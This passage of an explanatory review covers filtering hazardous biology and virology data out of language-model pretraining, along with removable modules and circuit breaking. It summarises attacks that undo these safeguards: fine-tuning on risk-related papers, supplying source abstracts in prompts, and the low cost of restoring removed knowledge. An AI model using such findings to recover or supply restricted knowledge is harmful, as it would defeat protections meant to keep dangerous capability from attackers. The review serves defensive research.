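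O'Brien and colleagues had this second problem. They trained their baseline until it scored 50% on the public WMDP-Bio questions, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore made two stricter tests, one that leaves out questions other language models could answer from the options alone and one that uses cloze scoring. Guessing would score about 25% on either.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU |
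|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

Both filters used the term list alone for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, the weak filter also used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. The cloze scores fell to about the level of guessing, so filtering works on a subject that is much rarer than medicine. But the baseline was only 11 points above guessing, so the experiment shows only that filtering can remove a little knowledge. The multiple-choice scores stayed well above 25%, perhaps because the models could find clues by comparing the options.

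The protein experiments test more directly how much the share of data removed matters. Maiwald and colleagues compared a filter that removed only proteins from human-infecting viruses, 0.11% of the entries, with one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8%. In a model with 650 million parameters, the narrow filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 and the broad one by 0.161. The narrow filter had nearly two-thirds of the effect while removing about a fortieth as much data. A small amount of training data can evidently have a large effect if it is the only source of a particular kind of knowledge.

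### Larger models

The medical finding that filtered models fall further behind as they grow has held up in other fields. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports the same trend for virology and the other restricted subjects, with both filtering and GRAM, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that a small model improves on virology text mostly by learning general English, which it can learn from any document. A larger model already knows general English, so more of its further improvement has to come from learning virology. However, they trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and they treated one GRAM result at the largest size as an anomaly because it was so far off the trend.

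Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in protein models. They scored the models' predictions of mutation effects with a correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and by 0.231 with it.

The viral average combines families that filtering affected very differently. The clearest drop was for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the 3-billion-parameter model's correlation fell by 0.342, compared with only 0.018 for the influenza family. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so they may have had little knowledge of influenza to remove. A larger or better model might have more, and we can't tell from these experiments how well filtering would work on it.

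As with medicine, filtered models still get better at the removed subject as they grow, even though they fall further behind unfiltered models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports this caveat about its own results, and the filtered protein models also improved with scale.

Critics also worry that large models will learn from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. O'Brien and colleagues filtered more than 400 million documents. If 1% were risk-related and the filter caught 98% of those, about 80,000 would remain. To support the worry, Shilov and colleagues cite a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour. In that study, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that the number of planted documents needed stays roughly constant as models grow. A larger corpus would then need a more accurate filter, because the same error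 rate leaves more documents behind.

The comparison with poisoning is loose, because an attacker designs planted documents to have an effect, while the documents a filter misses are a mixture. The trends measured so far also count against the objection, since filters that were far from perfect became more effective, relative to the baseline, as models grew to 5 billion parameters. But the objection is about models capable enough to learn a subject from a few examples, and models with 5 billion parameters may be too small to test it. The finding that SGTM leaks less as models grow is even weaker evidence, because the largest models tested had only 64 million parameters.

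### Getting the knowledge from the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt supplies the missing information, using 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of risk-related biology papers. The filtered models scored close to guessing when given only the question, but close to the unfiltered baseline when the prompt also included the source abstract. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages by itself.

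Another safeguard, circuit breaking, did better on this test. It fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes text on a restricted subject, so the model fails even when the prompt contains the answer. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles with no hazardous content quickly restored the knowledge in a model protected only by circuit breaking, though not in the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking and got better protection against several attacks. No combination withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model on risk-related papers and then put the relevant abstract in the prompt.

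O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search engine can find the information, a person could use the search engine without the model, so the model adds little. This is a good reply for simple facts, but it is less convincing for a technical paper that the person cannot understand without help. Their experiment doesn't settle which case matters more, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. It shows that filtered models can find an answer in text they are given, but not whether they could combine twenty papers into a working procedure, which would probably require some of the background knowledge that the filter removed.

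### Restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning

The amount of text an attacker needs varies enormously between the studies. The table gives the figures for filtering alone.

| Study | Parameters | What the attacker must restore | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Loss on PubMed articles | 0.10 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Loss on Wikipedia biology articles | 85 to 92 million |
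| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio | More than 305 million |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Loss on viral proteins | Up to about 1.4 billion |

These numbers can't be used to rank how well filtering works in each field, because the targets differ. In the medical studies, an attacker could match the baseline's PubMed loss partly by teaching the model the style of research papers. In the Wikipedia experiment, the baseline had trained on articles like those in the test, so the attacker had to make up for the content of the missing articles. O'Brien and colleagues required correct answers, and their filtered models were still noticeably worse than the baseline after 305 million tokens. A developer therefore can't use the amount of training needed to relearn medicine as an estimate for virology. The order of the methods is more likely to carry over, since in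 the Wikipedia experiment, too, RMU was much easier to undo than filtering.

Even the larger budgets are inexpensive. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs would cost about $50, and that restoring their own largest protein model would cost less than $80. Their larger models cost more to restore and needed a larger share of the pretraining data to restore the loss on viral proteins, whereas Rathi and Radford found that the share of compute needed for medicine fell as models grew. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more.

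For an attacker, getting the text may be harder than getting the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues point out that assembling the WMDP material took experts and a lot of money, and that collecting truly dangerous documents would be harder still. They don't know how good such a collection must be for an attack to work. Attackers of protein models barely face this obstacle, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may need to be combined with controls on access to the models or the data.

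Besides filtering, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching their models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the risk-related papers with incorrect facts, some subtly wrong and some wildly wrong, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. At best, this made the knowledge slightly slower to restore, and it often raised scores on the hazard questions. They suspect that the false papers still made the models more familiar with biology and therefore better at guessing. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression instead lowers the probability of the real text, but the failure is a reason to test suppression on hazardous text before assuming that its success in medicine will carry over.

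### Knowledge and the ability to do harm

A low score on hazard questions would be reassuring if causing the harm required knowing the answers and the model were the only practical way to learn them. The prompt experiments show that the second condition often fails. The first is more plausible, but nobody can calculate from a score how much safer a model has become. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, and that real misuse may also depend on abilities such as interpreting images and using software tools. If neither model could guide a person through laboratory work, one that scores 36% may be no more useful to an attacker than one that scores 24%.

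Like the results on medicine, the protein study shows how much capability a filter removes but not how much danger it removes, even though its tests use real laboratory measurements. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects better predictions about viral proteins to the risk that someone designs a dangerous virus.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Medicine and virology are both precise knowledge of this kind. Cybersecurity is harder because much of the skill of attacking a computer system is ordinary programming, which developers want the model to keep. The medical results are therefore a better guide to removing virology than to removing hacking.

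### Damage to neighbouring science

Filtering barely changed general ability in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by less than two points and the weak filter by about a tenth of a point. The researchers were surprised that removing around a tenth of the training documents did so little harm, and concluded that removing too little text is a more common problem than removing too much.

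However, MMLU may not measure the most important damage. The published sample of the term list includes "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories everywhere use to copy DNA, as well as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". The strong filter removes any document that contains two of these terms, so it would discard many pages about ordinary laboratory methods and vaccines. A vaccine researcher might notice this loss at once, but it would have little effect on scores for school and college biology questions.

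Studies that looked more closely at neighbouring subjects found mixed results. Shilov and colleagues' narrow filter removed only articles labelled as biology, but the model also became worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. In the medical studies, every method reduced performance on biology to some extent. The protein models were damaged least. Their loss on non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.008, and the two largest became slightly better at predicting which parts of a non-viral protein touch each other.

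Viral proteins are probably an easy case for removal, because a model seems to hardly need their sequences to learn about other proteins. But virology and vaccine research share most of their facts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* acknowledges that when a restricted capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no way to separate them cleanly. Even with a better classifier, the developer would then have to choose between losing some of the useful capability and leaving some of the restricted one in place.

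### A full model for vetted users

Like Rathi and Radford, other researchers propose giving trusted users access to knowledge that the public model lacks. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* gives the example of a biosecurity laboratory that gets a model with advanced virology knowledge, while everyone else gets the same model without it.

Training a separate model for each group of users would be very expensive for a leading developer. Removable parts reduce the cost because a single training run produces versions with and without them. Shilov and colleagues suggest keeping a pre-deletion copy of the model for trusted users. A developer can switch GRAM's four modules on or off in sixteen combinations. Virology performance was about as good with all four modules on as with the virology module alone.

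Adapters, a more familiar technique, did nearly as well in the main GRAM experiments. The researchers trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each restricted subject. Adapters worked less well when several were active at once and when half the labels were missing. They may be the simpler choice for a developer with good labels and only one restricted subject.

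O'Brien and colleagues propose a third arrangement, which relies on filtered models' ability to use information in documents they are given. The developer gives everyone the filtered model but lets only trusted users connect it to a database of dual-use documents. The developer doesn't have to change the weights and can withdraw access at any time.

All of these arrangements depend on the developer keeping control of the restricted part. Someone who stole the complete GRAM weights would have every module. With an open-weight model, the developer can delete the modules before release, but then legitimate users who run the model themselves lose the knowledge too. A serious attack may also undo the deletion. The GRAM paper tests fine-tuning with about 0.5 million tokens per subject and predicts that an attacker with much more text would recover part of the removed knowledge.

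### What developers do now

Besides OpenAI, developers including Meta and Anthropic said in 2025 that they had tried to filter harmful content from their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of them gave precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they checked the result. In its account of the study, EleutherAI says companies withhold these details because they don't want to help competitors and because describing their training data could expose them to copyright lawsuits.

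In 2026, Maiwald and colleagues described filtering as widely used in production models. Removable modules are at an earlier stage. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which researchers at AE Studio wrote in collaboration with Anthropic, describes the work as preliminary and says that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. The researchers still have to work out how to train a model with modules to be an assistant that follows instructions, and whether that training would weaken the separation of knowledge into modules. They also expect that some developers will prefer to avoid the extra engineering.
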